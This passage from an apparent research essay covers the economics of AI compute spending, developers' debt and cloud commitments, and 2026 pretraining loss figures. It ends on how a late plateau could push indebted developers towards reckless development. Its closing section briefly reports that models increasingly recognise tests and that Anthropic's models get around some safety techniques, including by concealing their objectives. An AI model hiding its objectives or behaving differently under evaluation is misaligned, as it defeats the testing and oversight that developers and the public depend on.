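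Goldman Sachs also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was below the break-even level, but it was more hopeful that they would eventually earn a return. According to Chinese news reports of its figures, the hyperscalers will spend about $800 billion in 2026 (界面, *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资*, 2026) and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (东方财富网, *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元*, 2026). They would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even.

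That target looks low. Spending in 2026 and 2027 totals $2 trillion. If 60% goes on chips that last five years and the rest on buildings and equipment that last 20, the companies must recover $280 billion a year to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. That would leave only $20 billion of the target for electricity, staff and profit. The bank may be counting benefits that AI brings to advertising and other businesses, or assuming that some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

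Industry-wide revenue totals can also count the same money twice. When Anthropic pays Google for computing, Google records AI revenue, but Anthropic may be paying with money from its customers or investors. Anthropic's bill for the coming year equals almost a quarter of the $300 billion, though some of it goes to companies outside Goldman's group. The investment pays off only if people and businesses outside the AI industry eventually spend enough on AI to cover it.

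### Depreciation and debt

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A company that pays $10 billion for chips with an expected life of five years records a cost of $2 billion a year, called depreciation. If it assumes six years instead, the yearly cost falls to $1.67 billion and its reported profit rises by $330 million, though the chips are the same. If a better chip makes them uneconomic after three years, a company that assumed five will still have $4 billion of cost to record.

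When spending grows quickly, depreciation makes the expansion look cheaper than it is. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips in one year, $200 billion in the next and $400 billion in the third. If it spreads the cost of each purchase evenly over five years, it records 20 + 40 + 80 = $140 billion of depreciation in the third year, although it spent $400 billion that year. If it then stops buying, it still records $140 billion in the fourth year. Its profits may therefore look healthy while it is committing the most money and suffer most after it has stopped.

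Delays in getting power shorten a chip's useful life. A chip with a five-year life that sits for a year in a building without electricity loses about a fifth of that life before it generates any revenue.

By 2026 even rich companies were borrowing to build, which added fixed payments. Higher interest rates raise those payments more for buildings than for chips, because building loans run longer. A five-year, $10 billion loan for chips costs $2.37 billion a year at 6% interest and $2.57 billion at 9%, an increase of 8%. For a building repaid over 20 years, the same rise in rates increases the annual payment by 26%. Peck notes that Bernstein and Cummings assumed no meaningful increase in the cost of capital, although interest rates were rising when they wrote.

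Companies that raise money by selling shares don't have to repay it, but they do have to meet investors' expectations. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about 50% to 65% a year from its third-quarter rate to reach that range. The valuation also depends on Anthropic keeping 40% to 50% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. If that share fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's value would drop by at least 70%.

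### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from selling shares to the public. At the same time, it sold about $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm. These companies make chips or memory, or sell the computing that Anthropic uses.

Critics call such arrangements circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, which may raise its share price, but it has financed those sales itself. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. Telecommunications equipment makers had this problem after the 1990s boom, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt.

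The circular part of Anthropic's finances is fairly small. The $26.0 billion would cover about 37% of its computing commitments for the next 12 months, but only 3% of the total. The suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public, so they did not set the price alone. They bought shares instead of lending money, so Anthropic owes them nothing extra if sales fall short.

In a different kind of deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right in October 2025 to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips and met other conditions. In effect, AMD was offering OpenAI part of any rise in AMD's share price in return for orders.

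Cross-ownership may make some contracts easier to change. Google and Microsoft would hurt their own investments if they forced Anthropic into bankruptcy over an unpaid bill, so they have a reason to renegotiate. But they would bear more of the loss if they did.

### How safe the commitments may be

Revenue growth is the best argument that Anthropic can pay. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the same period was mostly an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares.

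Growth has also made computing cheaper relative to sales. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Kahn's figures give 74 cents for the whole first half. The decline is evidence against the argument by Jason Bloomberg, a guest columnist for SiliconANGLE, that AI companies could face rising average costs as they grow. The expensive short-term capacity of the third quarter gives his argument some support, but Anthropic needed it because it grew faster than planned, and the cost could fall as longer contracts begin.

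Even so, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed within a single quarter, from more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to complaints about Anthropic's models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to recover. If he is right about the cause, Anthropic's ability to pay depends on keeping its models close to the best on the market, even when overall demand for AI is strong.

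Some contracts can be canceled early. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement with SpaceX that costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side can cancel. Payments from October 2026 onward come to about $40 billion, a small part of the total. SpaceX could also cancel during a shortage, when Anthropic would most want to keep the capacity.

The larger contracts are firmer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion owed to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver, so a late data centre delays its payments. These terms wouldn't protect it if a plateau reduced demand, because a provider with a finished data centre would have a strong incentive to deliver on time.

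Demand for inference also appears to exceed supply. Anthropic paid extra for $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which suggests it had no capacity to spare, and Google's executives have described shortages too. Waiting customers could use capacity that a developer no longer needs for training. But research makes up most of Anthropic's computing, so its customers would have to absorb a large amount.

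Customer demand may not last either. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) reports that businesses greatly increased their AI spending without a matching rise in earnings. That may be the usual delay while companies reorganise their work around a new technology. If earnings still don't improve, companies can cut their AI budgets much faster than Anthropic can reduce its commitments.

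### How revenue grows with compute

Nobody has established a scaling law for revenue like the ones for loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why capability tests are a poor substitute.

They compare a leading developer, whose budget grows exponentially, with a smaller one whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and training methods help both, so even the smaller developer's effective compute grows exponentially, only more slowly. Let P(C) be a measure of performance at effective compute C. After t years the gap between the two developers is:

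gap = P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

Here C₀ is the compute they both started with, b is the leader's yearly growth factor and a is the smaller developer's. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. For most measures without an upper limit, the gap shrinks to zero only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

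The same improvement can be small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps. It finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a task of about 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate raises success on the ten-step task to 95%, but doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, to about 138 steps. Under the 2022 constants, that halving takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A customer who needs only ten-step tasks will soon be satisfied with a cheap model, while one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the best.

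The distinction matters for long contracts because, on a meek measure, the leader's advantage first grows and then shrinks. It may be very profitable for a few years and worth little by the time the last payments fall due. A developer can avoid this if customers want whichever model is best, however small its lead. In a contest for a single contract, a slight advantage could win the leader everything, but a rival that moved slightly ahead could then take the whole contract away.

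Suppose revenue follows a power law in training compute, with exponent γ. A first model costs $1 billion to train and earns $5 billion over its life. The developer then trains two successors, each with ten times the compute and cost of the model before it.

| γ | Extra revenue from the second model (extra cost $9 billion) | Extra revenue from the third model (extra cost $90 billion) |
|---|---|---|
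| 0.154 | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 0.5 | $10.8 billion | $34.2 billion |
| 1 | $45 billion | $450 billion |

The first row assumes that revenue rises in proportion to the length of task the model can finish, and that the error rate falls as it did in the example above. Under those assumptions, neither successor earns back its cost. With an exponent of 0.5, the second model is a good investment and the third is a very bad one, even though the trend hasn't changed. A developer could then commit to the third model because the second had succeeded. Cheaper computing would make both successors easier to justify.

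In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs were four times those of a year earlier and its revenue was nearly 15 times as high, which seems to imply a much higher exponent, about 1.9. But much of that revenue probably came from better training methods, new products such as its coding assistant, and customers who were just starting to use AI. Growth from new customers could continue for some time after the models stopped improving, so rising revenue does not rule out a capability plateau.

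Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify exponential spending, and they call for research on how the two are related. A useful test would compare sales of models that were sold at the same time and differed only in training compute. Developers rarely sell such models, and they don't publish revenue by model.

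## 2026: newly published loss figures test the plateau reports

When news organisations reported a plateau in late 2024, outsiders had no loss figures to check the claim. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed with its own figures on 4 December. OpenAI's numbers confirm that pretraining did little to improve the models it sold between 2023 and 2025. The loss fell quickly in 2026, so whatever had held OpenAI back was not permanent.

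### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety limits, and was not trying to settle the argument about plateaus. He accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. OpenAI tested each base model (the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning) on one fixed, held-out set of code from its own codebase, which the models should not have seen during training.

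The table gives the losses of some of OpenAI's models and the average probability of the correct token that each loss implies, e^(−loss). The first two losses are rounded and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses and the capability scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

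| Model | Release | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
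| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | 48.1% | |

The loss fell by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the recovery to GPT-5.3, but OpenAI did not get back to roughly the loss that GPT-4.5 had reached in early 2025 until GPT-5.5.

### How the reports of 2024 hold up

Ilya Sutskever's reported remark that pretraining had plateaued fits the models OpenAI was selling at the time. However, GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could build a model with a loss below 0.90 even then, though it was too expensive for most uses. The flat stretch therefore partly reflects what OpenAI chose to sell. o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model or very similar ones. Outsiders can't tell from these three models whether OpenAI tried to train a better one and failed.

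The figures also give some support to the employees who found GPT-4.5 disappointing. The 2022 scaling law predicted that the loss would fall about 70% as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as it had from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It actually fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the second fall was only 43% as large, or at most 56% after allowing for rounding. A shortfall on this test is not surprising, since two of Bloomberg's sources had said the model had too little code to train on. It may have done better on other kinds of text.

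Reporters had described trouble at Google and Anthropic as well. Google has not published a comparable series, so the reports about Gemini remain unchecked.

### How sharp the change was

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, joined at the date that gave the best fit. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

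The ratio depends on how METR draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other fits put the acceleration anywhere from fourfold to tenfold. The earlier line averages over two quite different periods, since the loss fell a lot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly at all. The later line covers only about nine months. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, and the recent pace is nearly four times that.

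Someone planning chip purchases would want to know which of these rates will continue. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in February or March 2027. At 0.022 a year, it would get there between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

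### Four explanations for the fall

OpenAI may have been catching up on a backlog of its own research. Its researchers may have kept finding better methods from 2023 through 2025 while the company repeatedly failed to turn them into a larger model it could afford to sell. If so, several years of improvement would appear within a few months once it succeeded. The loss should then start to fall more slowly again, because the backlog can be used only once.

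Alternatively, OpenAI may have used far more compute. Outsiders can't calculate how much more from its loss figures, because they don't know the irreducible loss for this code. Under the 2022 scaling law, the part of the loss above that level is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. If the irreducible loss were zero, going from GPT-4o's loss to Astra's would take about three times as much compute. If it were 0.5, it would take 17 times as much, and if it were 0.6, about 62 times. A jump of that size would be hard to repeat every year, given how long data centres take to build.

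Better methods could have produced the same fall without extra compute. A developer can choose its training text more carefully, or change the design of the network so the model learns more from each token.

The possibility that has attracted the most attention is that AI systems sped up the research. Proof that methods improved would not show that AI systems were the cause. The timing is also a problem, because the fall began with models released in early 2026, which OpenAI must have pretrained some time before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that an improved pretraining method takes three to six months to show up in a model, so AI systems would have had to be making a large difference to research during 2025. They may have contributed more to the later part of the fall.

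OpenAI holds information that could separate these explanations, and most of it would cost little to produce.

| Explanation | What OpenAI could publish | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| It caught up after failed attempts | Losses of the models it abandoned between 2023 and 2025 | The fall slows towards its earlier average |
| It used more compute | Training compute for each model | The fall lasts only while compute keeps jumping |
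| Its methods improved | Small models trained with old and new methods on equal compute | The fall lasts while researchers find further improvements |
| AI sped up the research | A record of which improvements AI found, and how long similar work used to take | The fall becomes steeper as AI improves |

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the second item, a graph of the same losses against training compute instead of dates. Raschka had argued during 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become "boring" compared with reinforcement learning, and reads OpenAI's figures as confirmation. The figures confirm that pretraining improved in 2026, but for 2025 they show improvement in GPT-4.5 and hardly any in the other models in the table.

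The answer is also relevant to whether developers are buying the right amount of compute. If more compute caused the fall, OpenAI has evidence that another large purchase would help. The case for one enormous training run is weaker if better methods were the cause, though researchers still need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to such methods.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's figures help narrow down the explanations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in response to Pachocki's proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI used different text, so only the changes over time can be compared, and only roughly. The values below are from 机器之心, which dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September. The table instead uses 9 November, the release date in Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

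| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
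| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic also had a flat stretch from June 2024 to February 2025, when three successive Sonnet models had the same loss. Bloomberg reported difficulties with Claude 3.5 Opus in the middle of that period. This stretch was much shorter than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by 20% between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's fell by about 1% between GPT-4 and o3.

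机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. For the released models, whether it did depends on the date given to Fable 5.2. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or about 0.022 a year with the November date and about 0.031 with the September one. Ending with the November internal model instead gives 0.043 a year, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic presumably had better unreleased models in earlier years as well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had been so flat beforehand.

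The contrast between the two companies suggests that OpenAI's loss plunged at least partly because OpenAI was catching up to its earlier trend. Anthropic had not fallen far behind its own trend, so it had less to recover. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, Anthropic's loss should probably have plunged too, since Anthropic reports heavy use of AI in its research. But the companies keep their methods secret, so OpenAI could have made a discovery that Anthropic had not.

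Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Meta's Behemoth, the disappointing model of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁵. By 机器之心's account, Kaplan wrote that methods had improved so fast that a training run's total compute had become a much worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

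Anthropic's models kept improving without enormous training runs, so a limit on the size of those runs would not by itself have caused a capability plateau. That could reassure a buyer of data centres. But the buyer could also worry, because if a developer can lead with modest runs, rivals with much smaller budgets may be able to follow, and the return on a larger cluster would depend on how well the developer's researchers used it.

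### Why capability scores show no sudden change

If loss measures something important about intelligence, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in what models can do. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the long written reasoning that o1 introduced. A developer can improve this skill while the loss barely changes, and both indexes let models write at length. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

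OpenAI's models fit the explanation well. Their AECI score rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed, and by about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. OpenAI seems to have replaced one source of improvement with another, which kept the score rising at a fairly steady rate.

Researchers could test METR's idea by giving OpenAI's base models questions that they must answer immediately, without reasoning first. If METR is right, scores should follow the loss, staying nearly level until early 2026 and then rising quickly. In a related result for the earlier period, Epoch AI found that progress on most of the measures it examined sped up when reasoning models appeared, but progress on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks, did not. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI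 suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

dprkay raises a less welcome possibility, which is that capability indexes tend to produce straight lines. People write new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to the latest benchmarks. An index built from these tests could understate a real acceleration. By the same reasoning, it might go on rising for a while after progress on other work had slowed.

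nostalgebraist's argument that each developer had only one speed-up, at a different time, looks somewhat different beside the loss figures. nostalgebraist points out that if the whole industry had doubled its pace twice, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. The Sonnet models show that Anthropic could gain from later training without any improvement in loss, because the AECI score rose by 10.5 points in eight months while the loss stayed at 0.279. If large-scale reinforcement learning then reached Anthropic late, its scores could have sped up in late 2025 while its loss kept to the old trend, and that is roughly what happened. OpenAI, however, has now had two changes of pace, one in its capability scores in 2024 and another in its loss in 2026. The second has not yet brought a second doubling in capability.

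### What a loss on one company's code cannot show

OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out dataset is small. Toby Ord, who had described pretraining as stalled in 2025, worried that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI made the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a file splits into 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and 95 under the new one, and the loss per token is 0.91 with both. The loss for the whole file has fallen from 91 to about 86, a 5% improvement, but the loss per token hasn't changed. If something like this happened, the flat stretch understates OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

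The test code may also have become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Patel and colleagues reported that during the GPT-4.5 project, OpenAI found public code copied into the private code it used for testing. If the current dataset includes code that OpenAI's models helped to write, newer models trained on similar output might predict it well because they learned the same coding patterns. Testing the models on other text, such as unpublished essays or court records, would show whether the improvement extends beyond code.

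Even an accurate loss figure doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Loss figures might also become less trustworthy if developers adopt a limit on loss, as Pachocki proposes. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's warning that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Reinforcement learning could then restore the model's performance, and customers would never notice, since they don't pay for a low loss. A developer that wanted to stay within the limit would have a reason to do this. If published losses then levelled off, outsiders would have trouble telling a real plateau from one that developers had arranged.

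### How a test with a maximum score creates a plateau

Loss is one of the few measures of AI that doesn't run out of room quickly. Most benchmarks are exams, and no model can score above 100%. A common way to describe exam results is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the test. The table gives the scores of six models on an easy test (d = 0) and a hard one (d = 5). Each model is better than the last by the same amount.

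| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Ability rose steadily, but each test measured it well only over part of the range. Progress would seem to have nearly stopped after the fourth model if judged by the easy test alone, and to be speeding up if judged by the hard one. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. Mistakes in the answer key make this happen sooner. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 96%.

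A projection published in December 2025 shows how saturation on a benchmark can look like a limit on AI. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) drew an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The curve reached 90%, which Shukla treated as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at about 10²⁵ operations, then levelled off near 95%. Scores were rising by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ operations, about 3 points at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concluded that investors should look for companies with a useful product rather than a bigger model.

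Little evidence supports the curve. Shukla fitted it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. An S-curve with a given ceiling has two unknowns, its midpoint and its steepness, so two models determine it exactly and leave no data to check it against. The compute figures are also uncertain. If Llama 3 70B was trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the largest Llama 3, it used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times Shukla's figure.

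Shukla also took 0.34 from the 2022 scaling law as the rate at which loss falls with compute, but in that law 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.154. A tenfold increase in compute removes 54% of the reducible loss with the first exponent and 30% with the second, so a curve based on 0.34 approaches its ceiling too soon. The ceiling itself is also doubtful. If the gains start at 12 points per tenfold increase and shrink 3.6-fold each time, as Shukla calculates, they add up to about 9 points beyond 90%. Scores would then approach 99%, where a model makes only a fifth as many mistakes as at 95%.

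Shukla was right that MMLU-Pro scores would soon have little room to rise, and a buyer who needs nothing harder than MMLU-Pro questions should stop paying for larger models. But the projection doesn't cover harder work. In the year after Shukla wrote, AECI scores kept rising and OpenAI's loss fell faster than at any time since GPT-4. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and had become harder to measure.

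### Stanford's report on the limits of scaling

A more authoritative warning appeared 12 days before OpenAI's figures. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, chaired the 12-member 2026 panel. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel thought scaling was reaching its limits because new high-quality data was running short and computing for the leading models had become too expensive. The panel expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

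OpenAI's figures are evidence against the panel's view if the panel meant that pretraining had stopped improving. They are easier to reconcile with the panel's forecast about algorithms. McCandlish's statement about Claude models describes the kind of progress the panel expected, with better methods contributing more and the size of a single run contributing less. Loss can also fall despite a shortage of data if developers get more out of the data they have.

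The panel's other complaint was that AI investment had overtaken earlier booms but its benefits were not yet visible in economic statistics or companies' returns. It wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". Loss figures can't test this, because the complaint concerns a return plateau, and models can improve for years before their customers earn more. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it.

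### Fast progress on tests, slower progress at work

Two assessments from November 2026 give very different impressions of how far AI had come. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. dprkay quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

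Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of what was removed could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it.

dprkay redrew METR's graph of AECI scores in several ways to see whether other stories fitted. A sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the points quite well. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had sped up by about half for much of 2026 and had only recently reached double its old pace. There were other possible causes, too. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the most important factor. The scores also have wide margins of error,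 so part of the pattern could be noise.

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and models appear less capable in data on ordinary work inside other companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. It measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates derived from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the ECI estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes.

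The size of that gap depends partly on how each company defined a task and on the conversion from ECI scores to hours, which is an extrapolation. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which led the field at the time. But Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This matters for revenue because businesses pay for finished work and may not pay more for a higher test score. A return plateau could therefore begin while losses were still falling and index scores still rising. OpenAI's internal series covers too few months to show whether one has begun.

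## What a plateau found late would do to developers, finance and safety

A plateau would leave developers with less money for larger models, which should slow the arrival of dangerous abilities. It could also leave some of them owing more than they can earn, and a company in that position has reasons to take risks that a solvent one would avoid.

### Less investment and slower progress

Weak returns could bring on a capability plateau even if no technical limit exists. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling if AI investments bring in too little revenue. Training compute, which has been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and developers would have to rely more on better methods. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists a large drop in AI investment among the possible causes of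 a stall in progress by 2030.

The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The paper estimates the growth of "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware:

yearly growth = 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = about 11-fold

The amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. An ability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would then arrive in about 4.6 years instead of 2.9, a delay of roughly 21 months. If researchers also had less computing for experiments, and better methods only halved the compute needed each year, the ability would take 6.3 years.

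Safety researchers could use a plateau to study existing models. They need the time because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release. Governments would also have longer to write rules before the technology changed again.

However, a slowdown would not stop existing AI abilities from spreading. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that even without growing investment, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. If only a government can now afford a particular kind of AI-assisted cyberattack, a criminal group might be able to afford it well before a long plateau ended. Defenders' computing costs would fall at the same rate, but they would have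 to improve their defences before the attacks came.

### Why an indebted developer might gamble

Suppose a developer owes 100 and can choose between two plans. The safe plan is to stop building larger models and sell the ones it has, which would make the company worth 80. The other plan has a 20% chance of making the company worth 300 and an 80% chance of making it worth nothing. Lenders get paid first, and shareholders keep whatever is left.

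| | Safe plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the company | 80 | 60 |
| Lenders' expected share | 80 | 20 |
| Shareholders' expected share | 0 | 40 |

Shareholders prefer the gamble even though it is worth less overall. It gives them a 20% chance of keeping 200 after paying the debt, which is worth 40. If it fails, they are no worse off, because the safe plan would also have left them with nothing. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

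The temptation to gamble begins well before a company becomes insolvent. If the developer owes D, and D is less than 80, shareholders expect 80 − D from the safe plan and 0.2 × (300 − D) from the gamble, so the gamble is worth more to them once D exceeds 25. A developer that owes 50 could repay all its debts under the safe plan, yet its shareholders would expect 30 from that plan and 50 from the gamble. Once the debt exceeds 80, the safe plan leaves shareholders nothing, so any gamble that might pay more than the debt is attractive to them. With debts of 100, even a 1% chance of 300 gives them an expected 2.

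People outside the company may also bear part of the risk. Suppose the gamble also carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 of harm to the public, for an expected harm of 50. A developer with 80 of its own money could lose all of it in lawsuits, which gives it some reason to be careful, but a developer that is already insolvent has nothing left for victims to claim. Insurance may not cover the remaining harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

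Compute commitments act like debts in this example, but the example leaves out several restraints. Lenders can write limits on risk into their contracts, suppliers can stop delivering, and managers may care about their reputations or the people they would endanger. A gamble also takes cash, which a failing company may not have. Anthropic has large cash reserves and is now far from this position.

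### What the gamble could involve

No leading developer has yet come close to bankruptcy, so the link between financial trouble and reckless development is inferred from how indebted firms behave elsewhere. Some reckless development practices have already been documented at companies that were growing.

| Practice | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed release | Stories of leading firms hurrying their tests for dangerous capabilities | A developer with a large payment due would hurry more |
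| Thinner testing | Models recognise tests more often, which makes reliable testing harder | A developer that is cutting costs would test less just when it needs to test more |
| Poorly understood training | Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | A developer would adopt a method that raised scores before learning what else it changed |
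| Automated AI research | Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research | A developer would hand over more of the work with fewer checks |

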